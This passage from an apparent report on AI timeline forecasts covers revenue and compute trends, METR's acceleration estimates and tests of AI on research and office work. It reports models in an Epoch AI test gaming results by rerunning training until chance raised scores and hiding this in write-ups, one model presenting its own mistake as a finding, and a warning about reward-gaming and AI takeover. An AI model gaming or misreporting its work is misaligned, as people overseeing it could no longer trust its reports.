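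A tenfold error in the guessed revenue threshold would move the forecast date by only 15 months. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026. At sixfold annual growth, it would reach $1 trillion in early 2028 and $10 trillion in the spring of 2029.

Whether growth can continue at anything like this rate matters more. 80,000 Hours calculated that if Anthropic kept growing as fast as it did in the months before May 2026, its revenue would equal world economic output in early 2028. Revenue can also rise without AI becoming more capable. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so some of the industry's apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Gross margins on running AI models also rose, from 38% to over 70% in the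 year to May 2026. A company that spends a dollar on running its models brings in about $1.60 at the lower margin and $3.30 at the higher one, so this change could double revenue without any more computing.

### Whether three anchors are three pieces of evidence

All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs before calculating the dates, and took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident. If three separate methods really had arrived at the same answer, that would be fairly strong evidence.

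The three dates are not very independent, though, because each anchor only sets how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, and the same model then forecasts when a company will have it. If growth in computing power or software efficiency slowed, all three dates would move later. The three measures also tend to rise together, because models that get better at programming complete longer tasks, speed up engineers and attract paying customers. *METR Time Horizons* calls it "a bit suspicious" that time horizons, effective compute and revenue were all growing about tenfold a year, though its best guess is that this was a coincidence.

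The same people also chose all the inputs. Kokotajlo cut the required time horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him, and that impression could easily have influenced the guess about uplift too. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have leaned towards inputs that confirmed their views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Eli Lifland saw the result of the simple uplift calculation before setting the inputs for that anchor.

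The agreement gives some protection against one bad measurement, because the three anchors come from different sources. Time horizons come from tests, uplift mostly from surveys and personal judgement, and revenue from company accounts. If Anthropic's staff had wildly exaggerated how much AI helped them, the time horizons and revenue figures would not have shared the error. But the agreement gives almost no protection against a mistaken belief that AI will keep improving at its current rate.

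### The forecasters' dates

In August the three forecasters started from the same model and still ended up more than two years apart. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
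| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland pushed the model's date back because the model might contain unnoticed mistakes and a shortage of good training data might slow progress. Halstead thought the model was too confident, and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland expected the milestone around 2030 but also gave it a one in ten chance of arriving after October 2070.

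All these dates assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. The same people would give later dates if they included the chance of a slowdown. LEAP's forecasts don't make this assumption, which is a small part of why they are later.

The group has also published its older forecasts for AGI. It uses that term to mean TED-AI, the system that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Every row of the table except the last comes from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in April 2026.

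| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts both brought AGI closer, contrary to the joke that it is always the same number of years away. Kokotajlo's forecast in April 2026 put AGI in the same year as the 2021 forecast had, so it went from eight years away to three. Lifland's date moved 27 years earlier. In 2021 Lifland had deliberately leaned towards later dates, on the theory that people who work on AI are biased towards early ones. Lifland then moved the date earlier as AI did better than expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

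Both forecasters also moved their predicted dates later during 2025. In December, the AI Futures Project replaced its model with one that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding. The evidence of November 2026 contradicted that estimate.

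### How *AI 2027* compares with what happened

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might develop from 2025 to the end of 2027, by which time it has become superintelligent. The group thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates. Newspapers later reported, wrongly, that the group had been sure of 2027 and had then backed down.

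The scenario included many numerical predictions, so the group could check how fast real events were following it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's in February 2026, and raised this to about 75% in July. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. The least accurate prediction was about how much the public would worry about AI. Some events in the scenario had not happened, such as the Chinese government deciding to merge the country's AI projects.

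Another way to estimate a date is from the pace of progress. The scenario began in April 2025 and reached an Automated Coder about 21 months later. At 75% of that speed, the same progress would take 28 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in August 2027. At 90% it would arrive in March 2027, and at 60% in March 2028.

The weakness of this method is that it assumes the rest of the scenario will go like the beginning. Most of the predictions that anyone could check by August were about a period when people still did nearly all AI research. In the scenario, AI later takes over the research and progress speeds up. Being 75% right about the early period is little evidence about whether that acceleration will happen.

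### The revision of November 2026

On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided better evidence about the acceleration. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounts for four fifths of that 90% speed-up, which would mean that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues took this figure from the report.

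In August, the chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. On this measure, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in the summer it had been behind on most other measures.

All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over all of AI research, during 2027. They must also expect an Automated Coder by then, since it is easier to build. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, and the chance of superintelligence by then can be no higher, because superintelligence is harder to build than TED-AI.

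Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending AI's recent progress in research taste (the ability to choose experiments well) in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their August model that matched METR's finding, the median was February 2027, three months away. They didn't adopt that date, and it's hard to believe that a single new measurement could justify one so early.

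All of this depends heavily on one company's data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration was only 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. If AI accounted for 80% of that too, its contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Different analyses of Anthropic's scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help its competitors.

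Other people who took the report seriously changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slowed development. Mowshowitz also thought the forecasters should have made a large part of this change months earlier, since AI companies had been describing the acceleration for some time.

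In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) describes at first largely endorsing METR's findings, then becoming less comfortable with them. Tadepalli suspects that part of the acceleration came from Anthropic having more computing power for experiments. That kind of progress would continue only as fast as the company could get more chips, whereas progress due to AI could speed up further progress. Tadepalli also objects that the report covers only the automation of AI research. An AI that had taken over this work might still need data and experience from other fields before it could outperform the experts in them.

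## How far today's AI is from outdoing experts at everything

The results that moved forecasts in 2026 came mostly from work that a computer can check. It can run a program's tests or confirm a formal proof line by line. Much of what experts do can't be checked this way. A manager who hires someone may not know for a year whether it was a good decision, and will never know how the other candidates would have done.

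People who expect AI to outdo experts at everything soon think that AI that excels at checkable work will soon be able to do other work too, or will do enough AI research to find out how. People who expect it to take longer doubt at least one of these predictions. In 80,000 Hours' review of the year's evidence, Rob Wiblin lists the gap between "clean" and "messy" work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

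The gap exists largely because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result. If a person has to read every attempt, training is slow and expensive. Wiblin reports that the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest is feedback density, or how often someone doing a task can find out whether it is going well.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

By July, an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Over the next five months, AI settled much more famous problems, and OpenAI alone published results in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

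In October, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. Kagan-Kans (2026) discusses the proof in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee criticised the lack of proper credit for the earlier human work on which the proof relies.

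Later in November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The question had been open since the late 1970s. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the result the year's most important in computational complexity so far. The start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the start-up's system found the proof on the third day of a run.

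These results show that language models can do more than rearrange what people have already worked out. They are weaker evidence about messy work, because people had stated each problem in advance and a computer could check most of the answers. But searching for a proof is messier than the finished proof, because a mathematician has no automatic way to check whether a half-formed approach is promising. A system that works on one problem for three days has to keep judging which ideas deserve more effort. That judgement resembles research taste, so the proofs are stronger evidence than another high score on a programming test would be. They don't show that AI can pick problems worth solving or handle a task whose goal changes halfway through.

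### Tests of AI on AI research

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and running a business. Researchers can use numerical scores to tell whether a new training method produces a better model. But the experiments can cost thousands of dollars, and someone has to decide which ones to run.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can carry out such a project from start to finish. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each, with no internet access, and asked them to invent a better way to improve a language model after its basic training. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. In that method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

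On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Its method also made training much slower, and after Epoch AI corrected for that, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not help at all.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their working notes show that they knew this was misleading. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. An AI researcher saves a person much less time if that person has to check every result.

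The training data of two newer models probably included the human method, but neither model fully matched it. GPT-6 Astra did best, partly rebuilding the method without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several failed experiments. Since both models already had the idea, at least part of their difficulty was in carrying it out.

The comparison is harsh because human researchers try many ideas that never become papers, and Epoch AI measured the models against one that did. It also covered only one task, and Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

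A second experiment had a similar result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both.

AI does better on the smaller pieces of research that people choose to give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often agents finish tasks for the company's own researchers with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

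| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

On the longer tasks, agents' odds of success (successes per failure) rose 3.6-fold in seven months. If the odds kept rising at that rate, agents would complete 95% of these tasks by the middle of 2028. The same calculation for the shorter tasks gives nearly the same date. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

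That calculation is a weak basis for a forecast, though. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. AI is improving faster than the table suggests if they now give agents harder tasks, and more slowly if they have learned which tasks to avoid giving them. Eight hours is also very short compared with a research project that lasts months.

Between August and mid-October, agents completed 79% of the jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The second kind of job is programming, supposedly AI's strongest skill, so the division between "clean" and "messy" tasks doesn't neatly match the division between programming and other work.

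People still do the most important research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training there. Researchers did describe "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google says that Gemini 4 Argon has reached neither of the thresholds Google set for automating AI research.

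### Tests on ordinary office work

Epoch AI has also tested AI on some of its own regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI. The best models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

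The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI is two thirds of the way there. For instance, they proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented this as a major finding about the models it was testing. A human colleague would have had to notice the error and redo the work.

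Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to imitate. The models were better at programming and data analysis. Epoch AI had dropped making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now partly automate that step.

In November, Epoch AI, a small institute, tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its staff's work. None could do a research assistant's job reliably enough to meet the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that same month.

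AI could solve a problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis and still fail at office work, because the difficulty of office work often lies in knowing what someone wants, what they already know and which of forty facts belong on the chart. A newcomer learns this over months from remarks and corrections that nobody writes down. If AI fails mainly because it lacks this background, companies could fix much of the problem by recording more of their work and letting AI read it, but if it fails because its judgement is poor, they will need better models. Astra's mistake with the answer limit looks like poor judgement, since it had all the information it needed.

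These tests are too new to show how fast AI is improving at messy work. Epoch AI's staff test has results from only a few weeks, while programming tests have several years of results, enough for people to debate doubling times.

### How AI research could speed itself up

AI might not need to master messy work gradually if it could first take over AI research. AI improves partly because researchers find better methods. If AI does some of that research, the better methods arrive sooner and produce better AI, which then does more of the research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months.

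Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 4.5 months and the third takes about 3.4 months. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes nine months and the third takes more than a year.

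This assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but they would make less if they had to wait for chips to run experiments on. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, guesses that AI would have to make each researcher about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research. By the same rule, doubling the number of researchers would raise the pace by only about 47%. The table adds this case to the other two.

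| Assumption | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling needs 1.5 times the work, and chips are no constraint | 6 months | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Each doubling needs 1.5 times the work, and researchers queue for chips | 6 months | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Each doubling needs 3 times the work, and chips are no constraint | 6 months | 9 | 13.5 | 20 |

In the first row, the doublings would hit a physical limit within two years. In the second, a shortage of chips would prevent runaway growth, and progress would continue steadily at roughly the original pace. Nobody knows the real numbers well enough to say which row is closest, so it is too early to be confident that the loop would run away or that it would be harmless.

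OpenAI's researchers seem to find computing power scarcer than staff. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents, so a tenth of the computing power is worth more to them than a tenth of the staff. The question was hypothetical, but the answers support Kwa's view that adding labour would speed up research less than proportionally.

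More chips would ease the shortage, but factories can't expand nearly as fast as software improves. According to 80,000 Hours, the stock of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. The world's computing power for AI has been roughly tripling each year, yet the price of renting an H100 chip rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026.

Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. If a method's benefit appears only in large models, researchers have to train one to test it, and thinking faster won't shorten the run. The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments because they choose them well and learn more from small ones. Better methods also reduce the computing power many experiments need. This reply is hard to test until AI's research taste matches that of the best researchers. The repeated runs in Epoch AI's test were poorly chosen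 experiments.

Data could be a tighter limit outside AI research, as Tadepalli pointed out. To learn whether a business plan or a medical treatment works, an AI may have to wait for the results. Simulations and AI graders could replace some of that experience. But an AI will learn the wrong lesson if its grader can't recognise good work, and the models in Epoch AI's test were already exploiting chance to get better scores.

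*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, and was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up so far. People could still choose to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked AI companies to do so voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

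### How much AI already speeds up research

The loop matters only if AI makes research faster, and the easiest measures, such as the amount of code written, exaggerate its effect. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day to its software as they had between 2021 and 2024. But programming is only part of AI research. Epoch AI's first attempt to list every task in AI research has more than sixty, in six categories. Kwa calculated that eightfold code output would still make each researcher more than twice as productive, but only if the new code was as good as the old and no wordier.

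Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* that AI already automates a major part of the work, because it writes the code and increasingly the tests that check it. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up from AI. Taken literally, that would be as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings, with no AI help. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

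Surveys elsewhere give lower numbers. In one METR (2026) published in May, the median participant said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. Participants said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gives some tentative reasons to think these answers are too high.

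METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used an experiment, which avoids asking people to judge their own productivity. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so about four months' progress in AI made them 1.8 times as fast. This was only a pilot, and few research tasks have a result as easy to measure as a program's running time.

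More work by AI also doesn't guarantee more discoveries. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were running more experiments than ever, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that they also had far more computing power. The company has not shown that scientific output rose in proportion to the time its agents spent working. Over the previous six months, humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

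Together, these figures suggest that AI probably speeds up AI research noticeably but probably doesn't multiply its pace several times over. METR's estimate that AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast falls within that range. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that AI's research abilities are becoming harder to measure.

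### Why some researchers expect a short wait

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, used to be prominent among those who expected superintelligence to take longer. His interviews in 2025 spread the idea that AI could not do most jobs until it could keep learning as a person does. Earlier in 2026, he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

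The forecast relies mainly on the premise that AI will progress in AI research as it has in mathematics. The best objection is that checking an idea in AI research takes far more resources than checking a proof, so AI gets much less practice. Epoch AI's test supports the objection, since models failed to invent a good training method while others of the same generation were settling open problems in mathematics. But results in AI research can still be scored, and companies have an enormous incentive to train models to improve those scores. Patel's first date, for AI research, is therefore easier to defend than the second, for every field, which also requires automated AI researchers to solve the problem of messy work within a year or two of arriving.

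Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is more alarmed. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that, in a Toronto lecture, he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading.

This warning doesn't give a date for AI that outdoes experts at everything, but it assumes that AI will soon be capable enough to take control from people. A sceptic would object to that assumption. If models have learned to get high scores without doing the work well, their scores overstate what they can do, and capable AI may be further off than it seems. The reply is that an AI wouldn't need to be good at everything to take control. It could be dangerous if it were superb at hacking and persuasion, even if it were still bad at making charts.

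### Why others expect a longer one

Ege Erdil, a researcher in a debate Patel published in late November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), gives a median of 2040 for full automation. If full automation includes physical jobs, it is a stricter standard than outdoing experts at intellectual work, so part of the gap between his estimate and Patel's may come from the definition.

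A date like 2040 is plausible if chips, experiments and real-world experience all have to grow alongside AI, because millions of brilliant AI researchers would then spend much of their time waiting. The middle row of the table above shows how strong that effect can be. The best counterargument is that a shortage slows progress only until someone finds a way around it, and people have a poor record of predicting which obstacles will last.

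Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. These forecasts cover different events, and Erdil's deadline is a year later, but they differ less about the next two years than a median of 2040 suggests. Someone who shares Erdil's view should still prepare for the possibility that AI smarter than humans is about two years away.

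Other sceptics see language models as a dead end and want new architectures. The Decoder reports that a growing number of AI researchers hold this view. They think human-level intelligence needs something that more training won't supply, such as lasting memory or an understanding of the physical world.

Recent history counts against the confident version of this view. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought that making them work would take another decade. Two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool that had shaken the programming profession. Wiblin points out that nobody had visibly solved continual learning or any other supposed obstacle in that time. Companies had trained larger models with more reinforcement learning, and the models' error rate per step had fallen far enough for them to complete long tasks.

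The sceptics can answer that Karpathy was talking about programming, where feedback is most plentiful, and that a missing ability would show up in other kinds of work. The failures in Epoch AI's office are consistent with that, but also with AI being a few years behind at messy work and improving quickly. If new models still fail the same tests in 2028, after two more years of larger training runs, the case for a missing ability will be much stronger.

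## Computing power needed to train a frontier model

Each new generation of leading models takes several times more computation to train than the last. This growth affects how big a machine a company will use to train the first AI smarter than humans. Once a model exists, though, other developers can soon match it with much less computation. How fast that requirement falls affects how soon someone else could train an equal to the first smarter-than-human AI on a smaller machine.

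### How fast training runs are growing

The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI. The cost of training has risen more slowly, by 3.5-fold a year, because AI chips have provided about 49% more computing per dollar each year since 2023.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Companies may well have done bigger runs since, but they disclose little about them. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum discussion, estimates about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos, assuming that Anthropic ran 300 megawatts of chips for three months at 40% of their top speed. At the trend of fivefold growth a year, training runs would reach 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP nine months after Grok 4, so the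 guess fits the trend, but outsiders don't know how many chips Anthropic used.

### How long one run takes

The length of a training run depends on the number of operations, the number of chips, and how fast the chips work in practice. Suppose a company trains a model using 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s. Each chip has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, but averages perhaps 40% of that because it is sometimes idle while it waits for data. Together the chips do 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so the run takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

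The chips would draw about 150 megawatts, as much as 150,000 US homes. The run would take 347 million chip-hours. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour for two Chinese companies. At that price, the run would cost between $520 million and $1 billion.

The table shows how the length changes if one assumption changes.

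| Assumption | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s at 40% of top speed | 145 days |
| The same chips using 8-bit numbers, which doubles their top speed | 72 days |
| The same chips at 15% of top speed | 386 days |
| 1.5 million H100-equivalents at 40% of top speed | 10 days |

The last row is for the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It could complete 15 training runs the size of Grok 4's side by side in 145 days.

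Older models needed far less computing power. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could have done 23 runs of that size a month by December 2025. Colossus 2 has about four times as much computing power as the Atlanta site had then, enough for one GPT-4 run every eight hours.

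### The largest data centres

The computing power of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The table lists some of the record holders from Epoch AI's data, along with the latest figure for Colossus 2 and the largest site planned for the start of 2028.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
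| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.5 million |
| January 2028 (planned) | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 6 million by January 2028. The plan for Hyperion falls well short of that and implies a doubling time of about 11 months. Another company could still overtake Hyperion, but probably only with a site already under construction, because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

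Epoch AI gets the build time from satellite images, permits and company statements. It starts counting when workers visibly begin clearing the land and stops when the site can draw a gigawatt. Some companies build faster. Quartz (2026) reported that Colossus 2 was meant to reach a gigawatt in 12 months.

The sites' electricity use has grown more slowly than their computing power because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for electricity use doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold for computing power.

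### How much less computation the same ability needs

If next year's methods can train an equally capable model with a sixth of the computation, software efficiency will have risen sixfold in a year. Researchers have two main ways to estimate this rate from models that companies have released.

The simpler way to measure how fast the computing requirement is falling is to pick a test score, then find the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less computation than any before. A line through those models shows the rate. The other way is to fit a statistical model to data on many AI models and work out how much of their improvement came from extra computation and how much from better software.

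The lowest of the well-known estimates, a threefold gain each year, comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. The paper covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out later improvements in reinforcement learning.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They placed about 200 models on the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To separate the effects of software and computation, they had to estimate how much a model improves when its developer adds only computation. They based that estimate on just 12 models, all from Meta's Llama family, so the sixfold figure could easily be wrong. A check using the simpler method, which they call "quite unreliable", gave results from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold.

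The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which applies the simpler method to models from 2023 to 2025 and finds gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the results. For individual score levels, the gains ran from about twofold to 30,000-fold. A critic objected that some of the starting models, such as Grok 3, had used unusually large amounts of computation for their ability, which made them easy to beat. Removing Grok 3 and a large Llama model narrowed the overall range to between 16-fold and 44-fold a year.

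MIRI's estimate is higher largely because it measures how fast other developers catch up. Unlike the first company to reach a new level of ability, they can train on a better model's answers, and they already know that the result is possible. For example, DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training computation, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

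Catching up can also shift some of the computation from training to use. An Alibaba model in MIRI's analysis beat its predecessor after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training computation, but it cost more to run because it wrote out so much reasoning before each answer.

In February 2026, Ho's best guess was a tenfold gain a year, including all kinds of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The table applies four rates to the 145-day run.

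| Yearly gain in efficiency | Length of an equivalent run two years later, on 100,000 H100s | H100s needed if it still takes 145 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 16 days | 11,000 |
| 6-fold | 4 days | 2,800 |
| 10-fold | 35 hours | 1,000 |
| 60-fold | 1 hour | 28 |

At the sixfold rate, a run that once needed a 150-megawatt site would need about 16 of today's 72-chip racks, which together draw about 2 megawatts. The last row is hard to believe because it requires two years in a row at a rate above Ho's whole range. But even at the threefold rate, the run would need a ninth as many chips after two years, so the same supply of chips could equip nine times as many companies to do it.

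### Where the efficiency comes from

A tenfold gain each year would compound to a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Ho finds this suspicious, because the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain it. Better training data is one likely explanation. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter them heavily, pay experts to write examples and have other models generate more.

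Some inventions help more as training runs get larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that earlier work had found between 2012 and 2023. They retrained small models without particular inventions and reviewed other people's results, but could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. They also compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older design it replaced. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

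If that pattern continues up to 10^23 FLOP, the gain would exceed 20,000-fold, and most of it would come from the transformer and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so this estimate extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

The two explanations have different consequences for anyone with little hardware. Better data helps small training runs too, but a method that improves results only at large scale is of little use to someone who can't afford a large run.

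### What companies spend the computation on

Until about 2023, companies improved their models mostly by doing more pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that pretraining compute grew by a factor of a million from GPT-1 to GPT-4. OpenAI then used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 had needed to pretrain GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and OpenAI soon retired it.

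Reinforcement learning gave better returns. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of progress from further training alone. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less training computation than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is still the better model, though it also uses more computation for each answer.

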